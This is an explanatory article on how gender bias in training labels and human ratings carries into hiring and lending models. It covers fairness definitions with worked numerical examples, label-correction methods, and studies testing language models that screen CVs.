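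### Loan officers who favoured women

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studied an Asian lender whose staff decided on loans averaging about $450. The data cover 311,200 applications from 2015 to 2017, of which the staff approved 44 per cent. The lender also approved every applicant for one month, so the researchers could see whether people the staff would normally have rejected repaid.

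They estimated that the staff both preferred women and expected men to be worse borrowers. They then simulated the staff's decisions with and without these biases, and trained a model on the repayment records of the borrowers approved in each simulation. The table shows the percentage of creditworthy women who got a loan minus the percentage of creditworthy men who did, in percentage points.

| Simulated staff | Gap in staff decisions | Gap in the model's decisions |
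|---|---|---|
| Both biases | 9.69 | 7.49 |
| No preference for women | 6.94 | 6.20 |
| No lower expectations of men | 5.14 | 7.43 |
| Neither bias | 2.48 | 5.57 |

Removing both biases narrowed the staff's gap by 7.2 points but the model's by only 1.9, so about a quarter of the effect reached the model. The bias was weakened but not reversed. In a reversal, staff who favoured women would have approved weaker women, which would have made the model less favourable to women, and removing the bias would have widened the model's gap. One likely reason that it narrowed is that the simulated staff relied on recorded details and random variation, so they had little or none of the hidden knowledge that a reversal requires.

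Most of the model's gap remained even when the staff were unbiased, and it was then more than twice the staff's gap. Women generally repaid more reliably than men, which may have led the model to approve creditworthy women more readily. Hu and colleagues conclude that machine learning can reduce human bias, but in their data it did so only when the staff were biased.

### Inconsistent recruiters

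Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model can also correct a bias because recruiters are inconsistent. A recruiter who usually prefers men will sometimes interview a woman for an arbitrary reason, such as his mood, and the model can learn from how she does.

Suppose a recruiter can interview either a woman with a 60 per cent chance of passing or a man with a 30 per cent chance. A model is trained to predict whether a candidate received an offer, and anyone not interviewed counts as a failure. If the recruiter picks the woman 40 per cent of the time, her average label is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the man's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the model would always pick her. If the recruiter picks her only 20 per cent of the time, the averages are 0.12 and 0.24, so the model would always pick the man, and women would do worse than under the recruiter.

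The model corrects the bias in this example only if the recruiter picks the woman more than a third of the time. If the two candidates were equally good, he would have to pick her at least half the time, which would mean he was not biased against her. The recruiter's inconsistency therefore helps women who are clearly better than the men they compete with, but not women who are equally good. The claim about assertive behaviour compares equally good men and women, so inconsistency gives these women little protection.

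Cowgill also considers interviewers who undervalue women's successes. If they gave the woman in the example less than half the credit she deserved, the model could not correct the bias, no matter how inconsistent the choice of whom to interview was.

Cowgill's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's finding that labels of this kind pass on bias. They show that a more biased recruiter produces a model less favourable to women, while he asks whether the model is less biased than the recruiter it replaces.

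Bo Cowgill tested such a model at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive an offer. The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and human screeners decided as usual whether to interview the rest. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

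Candidates whom the model chose but screeners would have rejected were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews than candidates whom both would have chosen. Once hired, they were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on measures such as lines of code. The gains came mainly from candidates whom screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. Cowgill lists women among the groups who benefited, but his main estimates combine men and women, so they don't show how much women gained.

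An interview result is still someone's opinion, and interviewers who disliked assertive women could have passed that bias on to the model. The amount of code an employee writes is a better check, although a programmer can write more code without doing better work.

Cowgill also warns against judging a model by the weight it gives each feature. A model that penalises women may still select more of them than recruiters who penalise them more heavily. Amazon's tool penalised the word "women's", but without comparing it with Amazon's recruiters, we cannot tell whether it would have led the company to hire fewer women.

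### AI assessment in technology recruitment

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States. They invited 726 applicants, about three-quarters of them men, to answer interview questions online. Some applicants read that AI would assess their answers, and others read that a hiring team would.

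| Applicants who completed the interview | Hiring team | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.6% | 69.4% |
| Men | 60.4% | 47.7% |

In a separate survey of technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI. Women's fear of bias may therefore partly explain the effect on applications, as with the women who ask for less pay because they expect a penalty. The effect also means that an employer can change who appears in its records before it assesses anyone.

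In a second experiment, 507 people working in technology, most with hiring experience, scored applicants out of 100. When they saw applicants' names, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. When the researchers hid the names, the gap disappeared. When they saw the names along with an AI tool's scores, the gap was 1.1 points and not statistically significant. The tool had scored men and women about equally.

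The evidence that the AI scores reduced bias is weaker than it appears, because the average gaps with and without AI scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.22), although the gaps among the highest-scoring applicants did. Only 8 per cent of the evaluators' scores were within five points of the AI score, so the evaluators did not simply copy it.

The experiments also do not show what happens when a model learns from biased decisions, because the company that sells the tool does not disclose how it avoids bias. Avery and colleagues instead simulated the effect of a biased tool. Fewer women reached the very top scores than without AI once the bias reached 25 per cent, the lowest level tested that had this effect. The simulation assumes that evaluators would use the scores in the same way even if the tool marked women down.

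### Finding out how the records arose

A model is likely to inherit the bias if it predicts the decisions of recruiters who consistently favoured men. The bias is likely to weaken if the recruiters were inconsistent and the women they passed over were clearly better, or if the label is an outcome that the recruiters did not judge, such as repayment of a loan. It can reverse if the label measures achievement fairly, women had to meet a higher standard on qualities missing from the data, and the model can tell which candidates are women. Biased performance ratings can cancel that reversal, as in the first example.

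To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know which applicants the data could include, what the recruiters saw that the model cannot, and who recorded the outcome. The data must include rejected applicants, because data on employees alone cannot show whether women had to meet a higher standard. The developer should also check whether a zero means that someone failed or that nobody gave them a chance. Having several recruiters judge the same applications would show how consistent they are.

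The most direct way to learn about rejected applicants is to accept some of them, as the lender did for a month. Few employers could hire everyone, but they can interview some applicants their usual methods would reject. Axios' *When robots are recruiters* (2020) describes an algorithm that gave extra points to applicants with unusual backgrounds but was not told to prefer women. The algorithm raised women's share of those selected from 35 to 39 per cent. Employers can learn more about the people they used to overlook from such interviews, but if the interviewers penalise assertive women, the new labels will contain that penalty too.

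## What fairness definitions show when the labels are biased

An employer with no record of true quality may still want to check whether its model treats men and women fairly. Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of fairness that an employer can check by calculation. Some of these calculations use the recorded label, so a biased label can make an unfair model pass or a fair one fail.

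### Six definitions

To keep the formulas short, we assume that applicants are either qualified or not. Y = 1 means that an applicant is truly qualified, Y' = 1 means that they are recorded as qualified, and D = 1 means that the model selects them. The letters m and f stand for men and women.

Demographic parity requires the model to select men and women at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | m) = P(D = 1 | f)

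Equal opportunity applies this requirement only to qualified people:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, m) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, f)

These two probabilities are the true positive rates, the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom the model selects. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, which are the shares of unqualified men and women whom the model selects:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, m) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, f)

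Calibration applies to models that give each person a probability, R, of being qualified. The probabilities should be right for both sexes:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, m) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, f) = r

If a model gives 100 men and 100 women a 70 per cent chance of being qualified, about 70 of each should be qualified.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). It requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to choose a distance, d, that measures how much two applicants, x and x', differ in ways that matter for the job. Their chances of selection may then differ by no more than that distance:

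|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x')| ≤ d(x, x')

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in a 2017 paper of that name. The model must treat each applicant as it would have treated the same person if they had been of the other sex:

P(D<sub>m</sub> = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(D<sub>f</sub> = 1 | X = x, S = s)

Here x and s are the applicant's actual features and sex, and D<sub>m</sub> and D<sub>f</sub> are the decisions the model would have made about that applicant as a man and as a woman. To work out D<sub>m</sub> and D<sub>f</sub>, a developer needs a theory of how a person's sex affects everything else about them, such as their choice of degree.

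| Definition | What must be equal | Does it rely on the recorded label? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | No |
| Equal opportunity | Selection rates among the qualified | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Selection rates among the qualified and among the unqualified | Yes |
| Calibration | The share of qualified people at each score | Yes |
| Individual fairness | The treatment of similar people | Only if someone used ratings to choose the distance |
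| Counterfactual fairness | The treatment of one person as a man and as a woman | Only if the theory of cause and effect draws on ratings |

The formulas for equal opportunity, equalised odds and calibration use the true label Y, but an auditor usually has only the measured label Y' and must substitute it. Bakalar and colleagues point out that people who apply equalised odds or calibration in practice assume the measured labels are correct.

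### When raters mark down assertive women

In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. Ten of the men and ten of the women are assertive, and all twenty are qualified. The raters judge everyone correctly except the ten assertive women, whom they mark as unqualified. A model learns to reproduce these labels exactly.

| People the model selects | Men | Women |
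|---|---|---|
| Among all applicants | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Among those recorded as qualified | 50 of 50 | 40 of 40 |
| Among those recorded as unqualified | 0 of 50 | 0 of 60 |
| Among those truly qualified | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

The model's actual true positive rate is 0.8 for women and 1 for men. According to the records, however, women and men have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the model satisfies equalised odds and appears perfectly accurate.

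The model fails demographic parity, which does not use the labels, but it passes the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under that rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate here is exactly 80 per cent of the men's, and the model would have failed if the raters had marked down an eleventh woman.

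Under the rule, smaller differences can also count if they are significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). But with only 100 men and 100 women, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

The auditor would learn much more by separating the applicants by conduct.

| People the model selects | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Unassertive | 40 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

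The whole gap is among assertive applicants. To find this, an auditor needs to know who was assertive, but not who was truly qualified. The auditor could not prove bias from the table alone, however, because it does not rule out that the ten women were unqualified.

### When the errors are random

Now suppose that the raters mark down ten qualified women at random, and that the model selects everyone who is truly qualified. A developer could get this model by training on the faulty records. The applicants' features show who is qualified but not whom the raters misjudged, and 40 of the 50 qualified women have the correct label. Selecting all 50 therefore produces the fewest errors on the records.

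| People the model selects | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Among all applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Among those recorded as qualified | 50 of 50 | 40 of 40 |
| Among those recorded as unqualified | 0 of 50 | 10 of 60 |
| Among those truly qualified | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

This model makes no mistakes, yet it fails equalised odds when scored against the records. Its measured false positive rate is 17 per cent for women and zero for men, so it appears to favour women. To satisfy equalised odds while still selecting every qualified person, it would also have to select about eight unqualified men.

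The model passes equal opportunity because the random errors reduce the number of women recorded as qualified without changing the share of those women the model selects. The unfair model in the first case also passed equal opportunity, and it looks more accurate when measured against the records, at 100 per cent compared with 95.

Wrong labels can also make definitions of fairness conflict when they otherwise would not. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a calibrated model generally cannot also give qualified men and women the same average score and unqualified men and women the same average score. The exceptions are when the model predicts perfectly or when the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of qualified people. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result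 for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using the identity

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of selected people who are qualified.

In both cases above, the true base rate is 0.5 for men and women. A less accurate model with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 for both sexes would have a false positive rate of 0.2 for both. But the women's recorded base rate is 0.4. If a model's recorded PPV and TPR are 0.8 for both sexes, its recorded false positive rate must be 0.2 for men and 0.13 for women. Ten wrong labels cause this difference, but an auditor could mistake it for an unavoidable conflict between two kinds of fairness.

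### When equal opportunity recovers the best model

Developers can also train a model to make as few errors as possible while satisfying a definition of fairness. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether such a constraint could make a model more accurate when the labels are biased.

Suppose the raters wrongly mark down 30 of the 50 qualified women at random. A model with no fairness constraint will reject every woman, because that produces fewer errors against the recorded labels than selecting the qualified women.

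| What the model does | Errors on the records | Equal opportunity on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Selects qualified men and no women | 20 | Fails |
| Selects nobody | 70 | Passes |
| Selects every qualified person | 30 | Passes |

With the constraint, a model that rejects all the women recorded as qualified must also reject all the qualified men, which adds 50 errors. Selecting every qualified person then gives the fewest errors against the recorded labels, and it is also the correct decision. The model treats women correctly here because the constraint ties their selection to that of the men, whose labels are accurate.

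Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl prove that this works more generally. They assume that men and women are equally likely to be qualified, which also avoids the conflict that Kleinberg and Chouldechova described. If the only problem is that raters mark down qualified women at random, the constraint recovers the best model when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

Here r is women's share of the applicants, η is the share of people whom even the best model would misjudge, and ν is the share of qualified women whom the raters mark down. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0 and ν is 0.6, so the left side is 0.4 and the constraint works. If there were nine women for every man, the left side would be −0.08, and the constrained model would reject everyone because there would be too few men to outweigh the wrong labels.

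Enforcing equalised odds does not recover the best model when the labels are biased in this way. This is because, as in the second case, the best model selects women whom the raters wrongly marked down, and these women count as false positives.

### Giving some labels more weight

Developers can instead reweight the data, counting some training examples more than others. With 30 qualified women marked down, the records list 20 women as qualified and 80 as unqualified. If the developer counts each woman recorded as qualified four times, the totals become 80 and 80, the same ratio as the men's 50 and 50. Among the 50 truly qualified women, the correct labels then have a total weight of 80 and the wrong ones 30, so the model selects them all.

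*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) presents a method that finds suitable weights automatically. The method trains a model and compares selection rates between groups. If the model selects too few women, the method gives more weight to women with a favourable label and less to women with an unfavourable one, then retrains the model. It repeats this to bring the rates closer together. Jiang and Nachum consider this legally safer than altering the labels, because altering them might count as training on falsified data.

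They justify the method by assuming that raters try to be accurate, so that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the raters' bias allows. They also assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen definition of fairness. If that definition is demographic parity, then the true odds of a woman being qualified equal the recorded odds multiplied by a number that is the same for all women.

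To test the method, Jiang and Nachum took a set of images of handwritten digits and changed a random 20 per cent of the training labels to "2". A model trained on these labels identified 88.2 per cent of new digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent achieved with the original labels. But they had set the method to make "2" 10 per cent of the predictions, a share they knew from the original labels, whereas an employer rarely knows what share of women are truly qualified.

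Reweighting can also fail if people are missing from the records. Blum and Stangl give an example that can be worked through with 400 women, of whom 100 are qualified. Two-thirds of the unqualified women are missing, which leaves 100 of them, and the raters label half of the qualified women unqualified. The records then show 50 qualified women out of 200, or 25 per cent. If 25 per cent of the men are also qualified, the data look balanced and the developer has no reason to change the weights, even though half of the qualified women have the wrong label. An equal opportunity constraint would still recover the best model.

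### Why these corrections miss a penalty for assertiveness

Blum and Stangl assume that raters are equally likely to mark down any qualified woman. If the raters mark down only assertive women, the equal opportunity constraint may have no effect. The unfair model in the first case already satisfies the constraint on the records and makes no errors on them. The correct model also satisfies it but makes ten errors, so the developer would end up with the unfair model.

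Reweighting fails because it corrects the labels of all women by the same factor. Suppose half of assertive women and half of unassertive women are qualified. The raters correctly call 50 per cent of unassertive women qualified, but only 20 per cent of assertive women. Multiplying the odds of a "qualified" label by four would raise the figure for assertive women to the correct 50 per cent, but would also raise it for unassertive women to 80 per cent. A smaller factor would leave the figure too low for assertive women and still make it too high for unassertive women.

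A developer who knows that the penalty depends on assertiveness can treat assertive women as a separate group. Jiang and Nachum allow for several overlapping groups, and an equal opportunity constraint could compare assertive women with assertive men. If the raters had marked down seven of the ten assertive women in the first case, selecting all twenty assertive people would produce seven errors against the records, and rejecting them all would produce thirteen. The constrained model would therefore select all twenty.

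This does not work if the raters mark down all ten assertive women, because none of them is then recorded as qualified and there is no selection rate to compare with the men's. The developer also has to know who is assertive, which few employers record.

### Whether anyone can switch an applicant's sex

An auditor can avoid the labels by running a correspondence experiment on the model, swapping names and other signs of sex as Isley and colleagues did. If the model in the first case learned the applicant's sex from the name, giving the women men's names would change its decisions only on the ten assertive women.

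Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the reasoning behind such tests in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Developers who use causal models treat sex as one fact about a person, and treat things such as the person's choice of degree as effects of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is a social category, and that some of these supposed effects are part of what it means to belong to that category. They conclude that it makes no sense to imagine switching a person's sex while everything else stays the same.

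For example, a woman who demands a larger budget may be breaking a rule that her colleagues apply to women, while a man who uses the same words is doing something ordinary. If such rules are part of what it means to be a woman in that office, the two have not done quite the same thing. The Roizen exercise had a more mundane version of this problem. Heidi the cheerleader became Howard the football player, so someone had to decide what the male equivalent of a cheerleader was.

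The usual reply is that researchers can study the effect of the sex an evaluator perceives, without switching anyone's sex. James Greiner and Donald Rubin made this argument in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). A researcher can change only the name on an application, and a model can score both versions without remembering the first.

This is a good defence of name swaps, because whether a name changes the model's score is a fact about the model. It is a weaker defence of counterfactual fairness, which depends on what the applicant would have been like as a member of the other sex. For example, a woman might write cautiously because she expects a penalty for assertiveness, but would have written assertively as a man. A model that gives everyone an extra point for assertive wording passes a name swap, because her wording stays the same, but fails counterfactual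 fairness, because she would have earned the point as a man.

The objection still applies to how people interpret the result. A name swap can show that a model treats two applications differently, but someone has to decide which differences between the applications should count.

### Whether to compare only equally assertive people

In the first case, the bias became obvious when the auditor compared assertive men with assertive women. At another company, the same comparison could make the gap disappear. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are assertive, and the model selects 80 per cent of assertive applicants and 30 per cent of the rest, regardless of sex.

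| People the model selects | Men, first case | Women, first case | Men, other company | Women, other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Assertive | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Unassertive | 40 of 90 | 40 of 90 | 18 of 60 | 24 of 80 |

The two companies have identical overall selection rates, so neither demographic parity nor the four-fifths rule can distinguish the first, which applies a double standard, from the second, which applies one standard that more men meet. An auditor testing the claim about assertive behaviour therefore has to compare men and women who are equally assertive.

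That doesn't make the second company's standard fair, because assertiveness may not help anyone do the job. US law applies a similar test under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. A worker must first show that a practice harms one group disproportionately. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

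To answer the question about the job, an employer needs a measure, such as sales, that is independent of the ratings used to train the model.

If fewer women are assertive because assertive women get worse ratings, comparing only equally assertive people hides part of the harm. The auditor should therefore also report the overall gap between women and men.

The record of who is assertive may be biased too. Suppose the raters in the first case call the ten assertive women "abrasive" and the ten assertive men "confident". An auditor who compares only people whom nobody called abrasive will find that the model selects 40 of 90 women and 50 of 100 men. The women's rate is now 89 per cent of the men's, above the four-fifths threshold, because the auditor has excluded the women whom the raters penalised. It is safer to count what people did, such as how often they asked for a rise, than to rely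 on the adjectives in their reviews.

### Demographic parity when the labels are suspect

The best argument for demographic parity is that wrong labels cannot distort it. If an employer has good reason to think the men and women who apply are equally qualified, a gap in selection rates suggests that something is wrong with the model or its data. When the raters mark down 30 qualified women at random, a parity constraint leads to the same correct model as equal opportunity does. Some companies use a version of parity. Bakalar and colleagues mention a LinkedIn system, described in 2019, that balances men and women in the results when recruiters search for candidates.

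But equal selection rates do not ensure that the model selects the right people. The company in the first case could reach parity by also selecting ten unqualified, unassertive women. It would then select 50 men and 50 women and pass the four-fifths rule, while still rejecting every assertive woman.

Parity is also the wrong target if the men and women in the data are not equally qualified. Blum and Stangl show that this can happen when qualified people are missing from the data. If half of the men and 50 of 100 women are qualified, but 25 of the qualified women are missing, then 25 qualified and 50 unqualified women remain. The best model would select a third of these women and half of the men. To reach parity, it would have to select 12 or 13 unqualified women or turn away qualified men.

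Bakalar and colleagues are wary of such constraints in general, since they can harm the people they are meant to help. They cite lending research which found that equalizing false negative rates across races would lower some Black borrowers' credit scores. They argue that developers should keep predictions as accurate as possible and pursue fairness through the decisions based on them. That is sensible when the labels are right, but a model that accurately predicts biased ratings reproduces their bias.

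The US government now objects to parity on legal grounds. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, declared that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. It argued that if employers can be liable for unequal outcomes alone, they will make decisions based on race to protect themselves. Most of the opinion concerns race, but it also cites a ruling that applied similar reasoning to sex.

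The guidelines date from 1978 and were still in effect when the opinion came out. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported. The opinion does not change Title VII or prevent claims by private individuals or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

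These objections apply more strongly to making parity a target than to treating a gap as a warning. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer that finds a gap can investigate it without adjusting anyone's score by sex, and can start by checking whether the gap is concentrated among assertive people.

The next step is to get a better measure of quality for at least some applicants and compare it with the raters' judgements. Bakalar and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separately measures how strict raters are and how well they distinguish good cases from bad ones. Suppose raters approve 84 per cent of qualified assertive men and 16 per cent of unqualified ones. If they approve 69 per cent of qualified assertive women and 7 per cent of unqualified ones, they distinguish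 between the women about as well as between the men, but hold the women to a higher standard. If the figures for women are 69 and 31 per cent, the raters are no stricter with women but are worse at judging them. Qualified women are approved at the same rate in both cases, but lowering the standard for women would correct only the first problem.

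## Tests of language models that assess job candidates

Employers can ask a general language model such as ChatGPT to score CVs without training it on their own past ratings. Developers first train such a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. People then judge the model's answers, and the developers train it to give more answers of the kind those people preferred. Either stage could introduce a gender bias, so an auditor cannot trace a bias in the model's scores to any one set of ratings.

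In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues suggest that these biases may arise because internet text overrepresents certain social views and because developers overcompensated when they tried to remove bias. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied 29 models and 177 occupations. They concluded that alignment, the later training meant to make a model behave as people want, increases the influence of gender on its hiring decisions. Their result does not identify whose judgements were responsible for the increase.

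Researchers therefore run correspondence experiments on the finished model, much as they do on employers.

### Six models and 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS on 16 November 2026, tested how language models write and judge CVs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. They randomly chose which sex to mention in the request. Elass's (2024) registered plan for the study, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, also included requests that did not mention the job seeker's sex.

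The models wrote different CVs for men and women. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended sex 81 per cent of the time. A woman who uses such a model could therefore be at a disadvantage before anyone scores her application. Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) reports that ChatGPT portrayed hypothetical women as younger and less experienced than men, which is one way this can happen. In the PNAS study, giving the models more detail about education and experience reduced some of the differences in what they wrote, probably because they had less to invent.

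The models scored women lower than men in some occupations with few women, and men lower than women in some occupations with few men. These gaps cancelled out, so the average gap between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero. Correspondence experiments have found a similar pattern among human employers.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the size of these gaps in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). Scores differed by about 2.7 per cent in the most segregated occupations. Recommended salaries differed by 1.6 per cent on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, far less than the actual pay gap between men and women. A woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screen in occupations where women hold under 10 per cent of the jobs.

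If half of all candidates pass and their scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 4.8 percentage points corresponds to about 0.12 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the hiring penalty for dominant women in the pooled experiments. The difference may still be larger than the bias of human employers in the same occupations, where Galos and Coppock's line predicts a callback rate 2.2 to 3.0 points lower for women than for men. The comparison with employers is rough, because the share of applicants who pass a model's screen may be quite different from the share who hear back from an employer.

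Instructing the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias, while instructing them to favour women changed scores by more than 20 per cent, over seven times the gap in the most segregated occupations. This worries Carrasco Farré because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions to correct bias.

The study used invented applicants and English text, covered the American labour market, and did not follow anyone through a real recruitment process. An abstract of an early draft, listed on Elass's CV, reported that the models discriminated against women, but the headline average in the published version is near zero. That average depends heavily on which models and occupations the researchers include, so the gaps within occupations are the more useful result.

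### Tests that found women or men ahead

An and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each of about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned experience, education and skills to the CVs, and used names to signal sex and race. All five models gave women higher scores.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women an average of 0.45 points out of 100 higher than men. The advantage was 0.22 points among White applicants and 0.68 among Black applicants, because Black men scored lowest. Among large American employers, by contrast, Kline and colleagues had found that a woman's name helped White applicants slightly more than Black ones. Even differences this small matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to advance than equally qualified White men.

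*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) also found that models favoured women, using a different task. Each of 22 models read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and every model picked women more often than men. Knowledge at Wharton describes tests in which models rated women and people of colour above White men when names and pronouns were changed in CVs and interview transcripts.

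Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found in *Who Gets the Callback?* that most of the models they tested favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. They showed the models 332,044 real adverts from an Indian government job site and asked each time whether the employer should interview Mr X or Ms X, who had the same qualifications. These were open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for an employer to run on its own computers.

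The direction of the bias can also vary by occupation within one model. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, had GPT-4o score 2,350 Mexican CVs for each of six occupations, then score them again with only the first name and stated sex switched. GPT-4o favoured men as truck drivers and software developers, and women as nurses and primary school teachers.

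| Study | Task for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Automating inequality?* | Screen CVs and suggest pay | Near zero on average, with opposite gaps in different occupations |
| An and colleagues | Score a CV from 0 to 100 | Women ahead in all five models |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | Score a CV from 1 to 10 | Negligible advantage for women |
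| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose Mr X or Ms X for an advert | Women chosen from 1.4% to 87.3% of the time, depending on the model |
| Cruz and colleagues | Score CVs in groups of ten | Direction depends on the occupation |

### Why the results differ

The type of question accounts for some of the disagreement. When Rozado had the models score CVs one at a time instead of choosing between two, women's advantage almost vanished. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a large majority. Suppose a model gives two CVs the same score but adds 0.01 points to whichever has a woman's name on it. The average gap is only 0.01 points, but if the model has to choose, it will pick the woman every time.

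If one CV is clearly better, the model will pick it whichever name is on it, so showing the pair again with the names swapped produces one choice of a man and one of a woman. Women received 56.9 per cent of the choices overall, so the model must have chosen the woman both times in more pairs than it chose the man both times, by a margin of about 14 per cent of all pairs. Whether an employer should worry more about the scores or the choices depends on how it uses the model. A small gap in scores will matter less to an employer with a low pass mark than to one that ranks closely matched applicants and interviews the top few.

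Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to choose whichever candidate came first. Rozado swapped the names between the two CVs, which kept this tendency from distorting the comparison between men and women. An employer who asks each question only once might mistake an effect of the order for a real difference between applicants.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave the models no CVs, so a model that did choose between Mr X and Ms X had little to go on except their sex and the advert. This is a good way to expose a stereotype, but it probably exaggerates how much the stereotype would affect a decision between two detailed applications.

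Even with identical questions, the models gave very different answers. Ministral chose the woman for 1.4 per cent of the adverts, Llama-3.1 for 41.0 per cent and Gemma for 87.3 per cent. Model size cannot fully explain why Rozado's results were more uniform, because the 22 models Rozado tested included two of similar size to these, and both favoured women.

The persona given to a model could matter almost as much as the choice of model. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told Llama-3.1 to act like someone disagreeable, the share of women it recommended fell to 11 per cent. When they told it to act like someone very open to new experience, the share rose above 95 per cent. With the disagreeable persona, the model also more often refused to choose, on the grounds that choosing by sex would be discriminatory. An employer who adds a sentence about the recruiter's character to the instructions could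 therefore change the bias without meaning to.

Employers can also pass on their bias through the advert. About 2 per cent of the Indian adverts stated a preference for men or women, and the models usually followed that preference.

When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model to recommend women for half of the jobs, most models still recommended women for lower-paid jobs than men. The pay gap was about 9 per cent for Llama-3.1 and 57 per cent for Ministral, although an older version of Llama recommended women for jobs that paid about 16 per cent more. Depending on the model, between 21 and 38 per cent of the women would have had to change occupation for men and women to have the same mix of occupations.

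Carrasco Farré thinks that opposite biases in different occupations explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. Such biases can produce an average close to zero, but they do not explain why An and colleagues found women ahead in male-dominated occupations as well as female-dominated ones. The choice of model does not explain the disagreement either, because GPT-4o favoured women across job types in their test but men for two of the six Mexican occupations. The language of the CVs and the way the researchers indicated sex could both have contributed. An and colleagues relied on names, while Cruz and colleagues also stated each applicant's sex. In the PNAS study, names and explicit statements did not always produce the same pattern, and the models Rozado tested favoured women more strongly when the CVs stated the candidate's sex.

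The models' preferences also do not always match local stereotypes. GPT-4o favoured women for chief financial officer in Mexico, a high-status job that men usually hold. Cruz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Mexican undergraduates ranked men above women for financial manager. Developers' attempts to remove bias could explain the difference, but the test does not show whether they do.

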